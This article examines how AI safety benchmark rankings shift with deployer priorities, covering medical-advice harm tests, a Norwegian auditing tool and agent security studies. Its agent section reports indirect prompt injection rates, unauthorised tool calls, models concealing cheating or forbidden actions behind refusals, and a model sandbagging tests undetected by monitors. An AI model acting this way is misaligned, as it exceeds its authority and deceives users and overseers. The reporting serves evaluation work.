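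Privacy and jailbreak resistance conflict more sharply among the best models, with a correlation of about −0.69 in the published scores of the top 15. GPT-4o scores 91.1 for privacy and 51.4 for jailbreak resistance, while Qwen3.5-27B scores 48.4 and 99.5. Selection into the top 15 probably explains much of this. A model with poor privacy needs a high score elsewhere to reach a good total, and it can gain points most easily on jailbreak resistance, where scores vary widely. Models that are weak on both don't make the top 15. The correlation rests on only 15 models, and GPT-4o and two closely related Qwen models account for most of it. But the selection effect is general, so a shortlist of the best overall models will often be more sensitive to how the criteria are weighted than the full list.

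It also explains why the uses fall into two groups. Healthcare and research both emphasise privacy, where GPT-4o is strong and the Qwen models are weak. The code assistant and the content moderator both emphasise jailbreak resistance, where the Qwen models do better than GPT-4o.

None of these conflicts is inevitable. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and GPT-5 scores well on both sides of that trade-off, with 90.2 for jailbreak resistance and 87.9 for over-refusal. If developers build more models like it, the choice of weights will matter less.

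### How much weight privacy needs

The published scores also show how strongly a deployer must care about privacy before its first choice changes. Let w be the weight on privacy, and split the rest equally among the other eight criteria. GPT-5 averages 83.4 on those eight and scores 69.4 for privacy. GPT-4o averages 76.4 and scores 91.1. Their totals are:

S(GPT-5) = 83.4(1 − w) + 69.4w

S(GPT-4o) = 76.4(1 − w) + 91.1w

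GPT-5 leads by an average of 7.0 points on the other criteria and trails by 21.7 on privacy. If w is the weight on privacy, the totals are equal when 7.0(1 − w) = 21.7w, which gives w = 7.0 / 28.7, or about 24%.

| Weight on privacy | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (equal weights) | 81.8 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| 24.5% | 80.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| 40% | 77.8 | 79.6 | 82.3 |

A deployer must therefore give privacy more than twice the weight it would have if all categories counted equally before GPT-4o overtakes GPT-5. That is a strong preference, but not an unreasonable one for a company that handles personal records. Privacy got at least that much weight in about 11% of the random draws. Where the two models tie, Claude-4.5 is only 0.2 points behind, so a deployer who gives privacy about that weight has three almost equal candidates and should probably decide on price or on its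 own tests.

The crossing point depends almost entirely on one of the four privacy tests, which tries to extract from a model email addresses that appear in a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o scores about 96 on this test and GPT-5 about 10. Without it, their privacy scores would be 89.4 and 89.1, and GPT-4o would need a privacy weight of about 97% to pass GPT-5. A deployer that cares about privacy but not about memorised email addresses would therefore have little reason to prefer GPT-4o.

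QCRI's project web page, *LLM Evals For Safety, Security, and Privacy*, lists separating privacy awareness from resistance to data extraction as an unsolved problem. Measuring the two separately would affect the comparison of these two models more than any plausible change of weights.

### How far to trust the ranks

Deniz and colleagues chose the profiles themselves. They call the weights one reasonable version, based on regulations and official guidelines. They describe what each profile emphasises but don't print the weights. Readers shouldn't have to estimate them, though they could, because each profile has 15 published totals and only nine unknown weights. Users of the platform can at least set their own weights.

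Changing the weights can't account for a criterion that aiXamine didn't measure. Its hallucination tests cover factual errors, contradictions and statements that a source text doesn't support, but not deception, so someone running an agent platform can't tell from these scores whether a model claims to have finished work that it hasn't.

Several names in the table are also misleading. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast. These are small or fast versions, whereas GPT-4o is the full model. This weakens one of the study's more striking claims, that privacy fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because the two models differ in size as well as generation. The researchers last tested the closed models in November and December 2025, so the table is more useful for seeing how weights affect the rankings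 than for deciding which model to buy.

Some of the gaps between scores are tiny. Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 both have 80.0 under equal weights but rank third and fourth. Phi-4 has 75.1 in one of the study's tables and 75.0 in another, a difference as large as some that decide a rank. With few exceptions, the researchers ran each prompt once, so they can't say how much a score would change on a second run. The platform ignores empty responses if they make up no more than 1% of the total, according to aiXamine's notes for users. If all of those would have been failures, a test score could be up to a point too high.

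The study gives no margin of error for a model's score. If the error in the gap between two totals had a standard deviation of half a point, a measured lead of 0.1 would have about a 42% chance of putting the wrong model ahead. That chance would be about 21% for a lead of 0.4, such as Claude-4.5's over GPT-5 in healthcare, and well below 1% for Gemini 3's lead of 1.4 in customer chat. GPT-5's lead as a code assistant and GPT-4o's in research are larger still. With an error of that size, there would therefore still be at least three different winners, though many of the reversals lower in the rankings might disappear.

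Faulty or mixed tests are harder to deal with, because more prompts of the same kind don't remove the error. The researchers rescored everything with a second AI judge, whose scores correlated at 0.985 with the first judge's. That is reassuring about the judges, but it doesn't show whether the tests should be averaged together. Qwen3.5-27B scores at least 98.8 on seven of the nine safety alignment tests, but only 42.2 and 31.4 on the other two, which use content-moderation tools to judge the responses. Its average of 85.6 wrongly suggests that it is moderately unsafe on all nine.

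A month later, three of the same researchers took up this problem in *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which replaced fixed prompts with newly generated ones for 24 models and four of the criteria. They found almost no correlation between the two sets of safety rankings, which they attribute to tests that group different behaviours under one name. If they are right, changing the prompts can alter a safety ranking more than changing the weights did in the earlier study.

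### Two studies with steadier rankings

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, used a similar method and found that rankings changed much less. Their framework, RQEval, measures reasoning quality instead of safety. They tested seven models on 975 questions and scored each model on six criteria: correctness, consistency across repeated answers, robustness to rewording, logical coherence from one step to the next, efficiency, and stability of the written reasoning. They then ranked the models under seven sets of weights, including one for medical triage and one for legal work, and published every weight.

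An earlier version of the analysis produced substantial rank reversals. While repeating the experiments, Şenol and colleagues found two scoring errors. The program that checked answers looked for the right letter or number anywhere in the text, so it could count the "d" in "drastic" as the answer D. It also treated "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" as inconsistent because the wording differed. After they corrected both errors, six of the seven sets of weights gave the same order.

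The exception was a profile for small devices, which gives efficiency half the total weight. Two pairs of models swapped ranks under it, with scores of 0.662 to 0.657 and 0.460 to 0.459. The researchers ran no significance tests on such gaps and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

The ranking is also stable because correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency are correlated with one another (0.57 to 0.93), so shifting weight among them changes little. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring rules, since RQEval measures robustness only on questions that the model first got right and includes correctness in its efficiency score. Coherence is unrelated to the other criteria, but the seven models differ by only 0.10 on it, compared with 0.36 on correctness, so even the legal profile, which gives coherence a weight of 0.35, does not change the order.

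RQEval is therefore weak evidence that safety rankings should be stable, since privacy and jailbreak resistance have no such built-in link. It does show that scoring errors can look like differences between uses. Anyone who finds a rank reversal in the aiXamine scores should check the individual tests before attributing it to the deployers' priorities.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The models were given the same questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each of 50 outcomes.

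The order of the outcomes hardly changed. The rankings from two contexts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 again means the same order. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of estimated values across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Trhlik and colleagues expressed the value of a human life in money, it changed by a median factor of 1.89.

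The 0.96 isn't comparable to aiXamine's 0.455, because the first figure compares outcomes within one model and the second compares models with each other. The outcomes also range from small debts to mass extinction, and such extremes keep their places in almost any context, much as weak models stay at the bottom of a leaderboard. The order was less stable within narrower groups. For outcomes about human life, the lowest correlation between any two contexts averaged 0.71 across the five models. 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

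The changing exchange rates are a problem for any weighted total, because the total depends on the size of each score as well as on the order. Reweighting results from a neutral test can't correct for that.

A smaller experiment in the same study compared nine models. They wrote 2,500 texts each in five contexts, and the researchers ranked them by the emotions and personality traits the texts expressed. Agreement between the contexts' rankings averaged 0.66 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Models changed places between contexts, but the median difference behind those changes was 0.3 percentage points, which few deployers would notice.

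## Choosing a model for medical use

The healthcare ranking by Deniz and colleagues only reweights general tests, and none of their privacy tests uses a clinical record. To find out which model is safest for its patients, a clinic needs tests of medical work. It may have to write them itself if nobody has published any for its language or kind of service.

### What the three criteria mean in a clinic

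Patient confidentiality depends on much more than the model. The clinic's contract with its supplier determines whether the supplier keeps the prompts and who can read them, and the clinic's access rules determine which records reach the model. Two clinics using the same model can therefore face very different risks. The model can also breach confidentiality through its own behaviour, for example by copying one patient's test result into a letter about another, or by giving details to a caller who claims to be a relative.

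Models may be poor at protecting privacy. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 94% of previously correct medical answers failed robustness tests and 86% showed privacy breaches. If leaks are that common under pressure, a clinic probably gains more by limiting the data the model can access than by choosing a model one or two places higher in a privacy ranking.

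Both false and missing information can change a patient's treatment, but missing information is harder to notice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one. Leaving something out is deceptive only when the model implies that it has checked something it hasn't. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described medical images they had not been given. A test that scores only the final advice would miss this whenever the advice happened to be right.

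A model that refuses too many medical questions also causes harm. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a sedative needs the number, and a patient who gets no answer about chest pain may stay at home.

### NOHARM and harm by omission

NOHARM is probably the most thorough public test of harm from medical advice. It began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a patient. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. With the original cases, this made 1,100 tasks.

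For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good plan includes the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, failing to recommend a urine test would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

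A language model compares each answer with the list of actions. Its agreement with physicians, corrected for chance, was 0.80, about the same as the 0.78 between physicians.

Across 28 models, including some built for medicine, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The best models made severe errors about a third as often. In a later round with 20 models and four specialist clinical tools, the highest rate was 24.6%. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) had reported similar figures in March, with severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and omissions making up 76.6% of errors.

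The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had more potential for harm than the advice of any model they tested. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AILuminate but come last in NOHARM. A model can do well on both by refusing the harmful requests in AILuminate and helping with the legitimate ones in NOHARM.

These percentages don't measure how often patients are injured. The scoring often counts an action as missing if the model implies it without stating it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a clinician might handle anyway. The harm would occur only if somebody followed the plan as though it were complete. The cases are mostly puzzling but low-urgency outpatient problems from one American health system, so the results are a weaker guide for an emergency department.

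### Counting severe errors more heavily

NOHARM gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission would be a severe error, two whose omission would be moderate, and four whose omission would be mild. Their total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44.

| Plan | Actions covered | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All except the severe one | 6/7 = 86% | 20/44 = 45% |
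| B | The severe one and one moderate one | 2/7 = 29% | 32/44 = 73% |

A simple count favours plan A, but the weighted score favours B, which includes the action that the patient most needs.

This weighted share is the plan's recall (R). Its precision (P) is the weighted share of its recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. NOHARM combines them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

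F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they differ widely, so a model can't make up for a dangerously short plan by making only safe suggestions. A model could raise its recall by writing longer answers, so the researchers tested a length penalty, but it hardly changed the ranking.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because slightly different weights gave nearly the same ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95. This makes the ranking more stable, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital could reasonably prefer to compare models by their rate of severe errors alone.

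### Can a general score replace a medical one?

Wu and colleagues compared NOHARM with tests of general intelligence and medical knowledge. Across all models, the other tests explained a median of 62% of the variation in F1 and 53% of the variation in severe-error rates. Among the better half of the models, these figures fell to 20% and 9%.

Part of this drop is automatic, because correlations weaken when the models are more alike. If scores followed a bell curve, keeping only the top half of models on one test would reduce 53% to about 29% and 62% to about 37%. The observed figures are lower still, though with so few models, chance could explain some of the difference. General scores can help a clinic rule out weak models, but they help little in choosing among the best ones. The comparison concerns tests of ability, so it is only indirect evidence about general safety rankings.

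Medical tests of AI models can also disagree with each other. In NOHARM, several clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, did better than the leading general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 items from existing medical tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison of the same two tools with newer general models. The general models also did better on 100 questions from physicians. Graders marked the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and avoidance of harm.

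The studies used different questions and did not all test the same products, so neither result disproves the other. Wu and colleagues found that general models did their best only when the prompt asked for thoroughness, while clinical tools did not need that instruction. A clinic that left it out could therefore get a different ranking from one that included it.

Even within NOHARM, the top-ranked system depends on the measure. Doximity, an American network for doctors, says its assistant ranked first for safety, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, says its tool ranked first overall, citing the F1 score. Both claims could be true, but both come from companies selling the products, and Wu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish several leading systems from the best one.

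"Medical use" also covers many kinds of work. MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks from Stanford, sorts its tests by clinical task. According to Stanford HAI, its 31 datasets, 11 of them new, cover tasks from writing diagnostic reports to educating patients. A clinic that only wants help with letters should look at the documentation results, because a model's high average score could come mostly from diagnosis.

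### Patients and staff

The same advice can be safe for one patient and risky for another. Kempermann and colleagues found that their AI judge gave lower safety ratings when told that a user was highly vulnerable. In a second experiment, they tested whether users could get safer advice by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers.

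For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, still about a point below the rating from a judge given no information about the user. The choice of facts made little difference. For health questions, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant.

A clinic has an advantage over a public chatbot because it already holds the patient's record and can add it to the prompt. This could make the advice safer, but it also exposes more private information to the model and its supplier. The experiment used at most five facts, so it doesn't show how much of the record a clinic would need to include.

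The benefit of a higher-scoring model also depends on how staff use it. Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write plans for six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but many physicians made little use of it. Those who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out the model's good advice. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own plans. A clinic may therefore gain more by changing how staff use an assistant than by replacing it with the next model up in the ranking.

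A clinic can use more than one model. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's plan, the results averaged 2.6 points better than when a model reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and a weak reviewer could cancel the benefit. A clinic can't tell from a ranking of individual models which pair would work best.

### SimpleAudit: testing without a benchmark

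A Norwegian clinic has a further problem, because most safety tests are in English and the main collection of Norwegian language tests has no safety section. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for deployers in this position. Most of the researchers work at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, and one, Sunniva Maria Stordal Bjørklund, works at the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

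SimpleAudit uses three language models. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* plays the user and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over several turns, starting from a written scenario. The *judge* reads the conversation and gives it a grade from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. With N scenarios and a grade of sᵢ for scenario i, the target's score is:

Score = 100 / (4N) × Σ sᵢ

SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, which is the share of scenarios graded 0. A model graded 2 on every scenario and a model graded 4 on half and 0 on the rest would both score 50, but the second would fail critically in half the scenarios.

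Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to check SimpleAudit's scores against, so they tested it in other ways, including by comparing ordinary models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. A randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a run of its altered copy 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the models involved. This shows that SimpleAudit can detect missing refusals, but not that its scores predict harm to Norwegian patients.

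### Borealis and Gemma 3

The researchers then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, running each of 36 Norwegian scenarios ten times. The table shows Borealis's score minus Gemma's in percentage points, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Size | Overall | Healthcare | Public services | Safety | Norwegian language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.8 | +2.5 | −0.2 | +1.9 | −1.2 |
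| 4B | +14.2 | +24.0 | +15.2 | +10.6 | +4.1 |
| 12B | +7.0 | +9.5 | +10.2 | +7.8 | −0.9 |
| 27B | +6.0 | +8.2 | +8.2 | +5.0 | +1.6 |

At 27B, Borealis has a higher average score than Gemma in all four categories, so it would stay ahead however a clinic weighted them. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* nevertheless presents the result as proof that there is no simple answer, because Borealis did better on healthcare and public services while Gemma did better on several language scenarios.

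Gemma's advantage at that size is a critical failure rate 3.8 points lower than Borealis's on the language scenarios. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios with ten runs each, so the gap is three conversations out of 80. Over all 360 conversations, Borealis failed critically in 55 and Gemma in 82. A deployer that looked only at critical failures and split the remaining weight equally would have to give language about 74% of the weight before Gemma ranked higher.

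Neither model did well. Borealis 27B scored 43.7% overall, and only 21.7% of its conversations passed. A ranking alone would not show that a clinic with a reasonable minimum standard might reject both.

A separate experiment with seven models shows what can happen when a clinic relies on a general English score. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | English safety | English health | Norwegian healthcare |
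|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 69 | 58 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83 | 68 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90 | 69 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 78 | 70 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 32 | 50 |

The English safety ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.71 with the English health ranking and 0.62 with the Norwegian healthcare ranking. Some of the reversals are between models with nearly equal scores, but Qwen 4B beats Gemma 27B by 49 points on English safety and loses to it by 22 on Norwegian healthcare. Qwen 4B also leads on English health, so the language is a more likely cause than the medical subject matter. The judge was a Qwen model and could have favoured its own family, but this would explain the reversal only if the bias were much stronger in English.

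### The choice of auditor

The auditor can change the result of a comparison. With local models in all three roles, the target had the largest effect on the score (0.52 out of a maximum of 1), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). Adding GPT-5 as an auditor and judge raised the auditor's effect to 0.39.

A weak auditor doesn't push hard enough to reveal problems. As the auditor, GPT-5 pushed so hard that all the ordinary models scored within a narrow band. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor to the ability of the models under test. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a clinic that expects determined attackers would still want to know how its chosen model performs against a strong auditor.

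A judge that is too harsh on every model distorts a comparison less, because much of the error cancels out. But small judges can miss serious failures. The smallest one passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious or critical. The two larger local judges did so for about 10%.

### What a deployer gains and pays

A clinic that runs its own test can use its own language, rules and typical requests, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. SimpleAudit can run entirely on local computers, so prompts and transcripts don't have to leave the building. A private test is also harder for a developer to train for. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the risk with published tests by deliberately building two systems to exploit NOHARM's published cases. Both did almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones.

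Testing takes a moderate amount of computing. In tests with eight scenarios, a SimpleAudit run used about 422,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If token use rises in proportion to the number of scenarios, ten runs of all 36 would take about 19 million tokens per model. The repeats are worth running because, given how much the scores varied between runs, a single run of the 27B comparison would put Gemma ahead of Borealis about one time in five.

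Expert time is likely to be the larger expense, because clinicians have to write realistic scenarios, decide what counts as a critical failure and read the worst conversations. If they overlook an important risk, the score will not reflect it, however precise it is. The results can't be compared directly with those of another clinic that used different scenarios or a different auditor. A deployer that already prefers one model could choose an auditor too weak to expose that model's faults, so deployers should publish the whole set-up and let others repeat the test.

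Few small clinics could do all this alone. A national health authority could write and maintain one set of scenarios for common clinical tasks and publish the results for each task, along with the critical rates. Each clinic would then only need to add a few scenarios of its own and test the model with the prompt, filters and records it plans to use.

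## Choosing a model for an agent platform

A doctor can read a clinic assistant's advice before acting on it. An agent acts first and reports afterwards. It works through tools, which are functions that let the model search a mailbox, change a file or send a payment, and it may call many of them before anyone looks at the result. An agent platform therefore has to consider four failures that a chatbot test can miss:

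- The agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
- The agent goes beyond its authority, for example by opening records that the task doesn't require.
- The agent gives a false report of what it did.
- The agent completes a harmful task for its own user over many steps.

AILuminate tests models in single exchanges, so it can't detect these failures. aiXamine's code-assistant ranking emphasises the security of the code a model writes, not what the model does with a customer's account.

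### Hidden instructions

The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark came out of a 2025 competition on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in documents. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Documents were therefore the riskier channel overall, but because these rates are averages over all the models, they don't show whether the models rank differently on the two channels.

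The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attempt, and most did so in nearly every scenario after 10 to 100 attempts. A platform that expects persistent attackers therefore needs results for repeated attempts.

Anthropic published such results in July 2026 for its Claude models and several competitors, using a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

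| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to matter to almost any platform. But Anthropic makes the four best models in its own table, and the table predates GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of hidden attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built, and also used this approach to train the model, so other attackers may do better.

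Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacks used, so 0.21% and 2.0% can't be used to rank Astra against Opus 5. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in an open competition, the lowest rate of 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

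The choice also depends on the kind of work the agent will do. VentureBeat lists attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the agent was working. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios for browser agents in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. A platform with its own browser software can't assume it would get the same result.

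### Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents carry out malicious requests from their own users. The researchers wrote 110 tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and varied them to make 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, and the harm score gives credit for partial progress.

This harm score depends on both a model's willingness to do harmful tasks and its ability to complete them. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro (75.5% vs. 78.4%), yet its harm score was less than half as high (7.4% vs. 15.7%) because it was worse at the tasks it accepted. A platform that chooses a model by lowest harm score alone may therefore pick one that is incompetent rather than careful.

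Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as chat questions for four models. Without a jailbreak, all four refused more often in chat than as agents, but they ranked in the same order by refusal rate. With a jailbreak, the order changed. Claude 3 Haiku was the safest agent, refusing 90.9% of tasks while Claude 3 Opus refused 68.2%, but in chat Opus refused everything and Haiku refused 72.7%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 44 prompts, and all four models date from 2024.

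A newer comparison, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data.

| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% |
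| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% |

Five of the ten pairs of models change order between the two columns, so Kendall's tau is 0. Qwen3 nearly matches the best model in chat but ranks last with tools. When it refused a request in chat, it still made an unsafe tool call for the matching request 51.9% of the time.

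Command R ranks first with tools on unsafe calls per request because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so it would rank last or joint last by the share of its calls that are unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Training a model to refuse in writing doesn't reliably teach it which tool calls to refuse. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which such training carried over to tool calls in three cases, but two other models, Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

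The system prompt can also change how models rank. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time with jailbreak attempts in six regulated fields. They used three versions of the system prompt: one with nothing added, one with a reminder to check that each action is authorised, and one that encouraged the model to use tools freely. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

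| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude ranks first in every column, but the other five models change order so much that the rankings in the last two columns are almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau = 0.07). GPT-5.2 with the safety reminder does about as well as Claude with a prompt that encourages tool use, so a platform should try a better system prompt before paying for a different model.

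As with Command R, much of Claude's lead comes from making fewer tool calls. With the neutral prompt, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. Avoiding tools is the right response to a jailbreak, but a platform operator also needs to check that the model uses them for legitimate work.

No adequate comparison of chat refusal and agent behaviour seems to exist for today's leading models. AgentHarm's chat comparison covers four old models, Gupta and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models, and Cartagena and Teixeira did not run a separate chat test. These studies give platform operators good reason to distrust a chat ranking, but they don't show which current model to choose.

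### Unauthorised actions and false reports

An agent can exceed its authority without any malicious request. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran legitimate tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 made forbidden calls in 14.2% of them, while Claude made none in 648 runs. In one case, DeepSeek had to check a single setting but also fetched the entire configuration. The researchers score such calls as false alarms, but a platform that promises its customers limited access might well count them as violations.

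Leading models differed sharply in how often they took unauthorised actions in a July 2026 cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The models had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off.

False reports are harder to measure because someone has to compare what the agent said with the record of what it did. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that in other AISI tests, models that had cheated on a task often failed to admit it when questioned. An attacker can also cause a false report. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to succeed. At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models.

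Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often a model that refused in its final message had already attempted the forbidden action. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Claude, the figure was 7%. Some of these refusals may be honest, since a model can fetch a record, realise that it is confidential and decline to share it. A customer would still be wrong to conclude from the refusal that the agent never opened the record.

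*The MASK Benchmark*, the best-known honesty benchmark, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests for invented statistics, half-written drafts that contain falsehoods, and chances to repeat an earlier lie. None involves an agent's report on its own work, and no public successor appears to rank current models on such reports.

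### Can a deployer weight deception like any other criterion?

Some people would object to weighting deception like any other category, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score too high on privacy, refusals and everything else. Those scores mislead even the deployers who care least about honesty.

Suppose that a model's published score on criterion i is dᵢ points higher than its score would be in ordinary use. The published total is then too high by:

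Σ wᵢdᵢ

If the score on every criterion is d points too high, the total is also d points too high whatever the weights, because the weights add up to 1.

If model P scores 88 on every criterion, both in tests and in use, while model Q scores 90 in tests and 80 in use, Q beats P on every criterion in the published profile. Every deployer would therefore choose Q, although P is eight points better in use. Adding an honesty test on which P scores 88 and Q scores 60 would still leave Q first for any deployer who gives honesty a weight below about 7%. A minimum honesty score above 60 would exclude Q for every deployer.

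OpenAI's own account of Astra gives this argument some support. OpenAI says that the lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being tested. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it. But in these experiments OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the results are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do, and a deployer can't use them to calculate how much to lower a score.

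A low honesty score on MASK doesn't by itself make a model's other safety scores unreliable. They are unreliable only if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, which MASK doesn't measure. A model might lie to customers when a system prompt pushes it to, yet behave the same way in tests and in use. An agent platform would have good reason to avoid that model, but its low honesty score would be no reason to doubt its privacy score.

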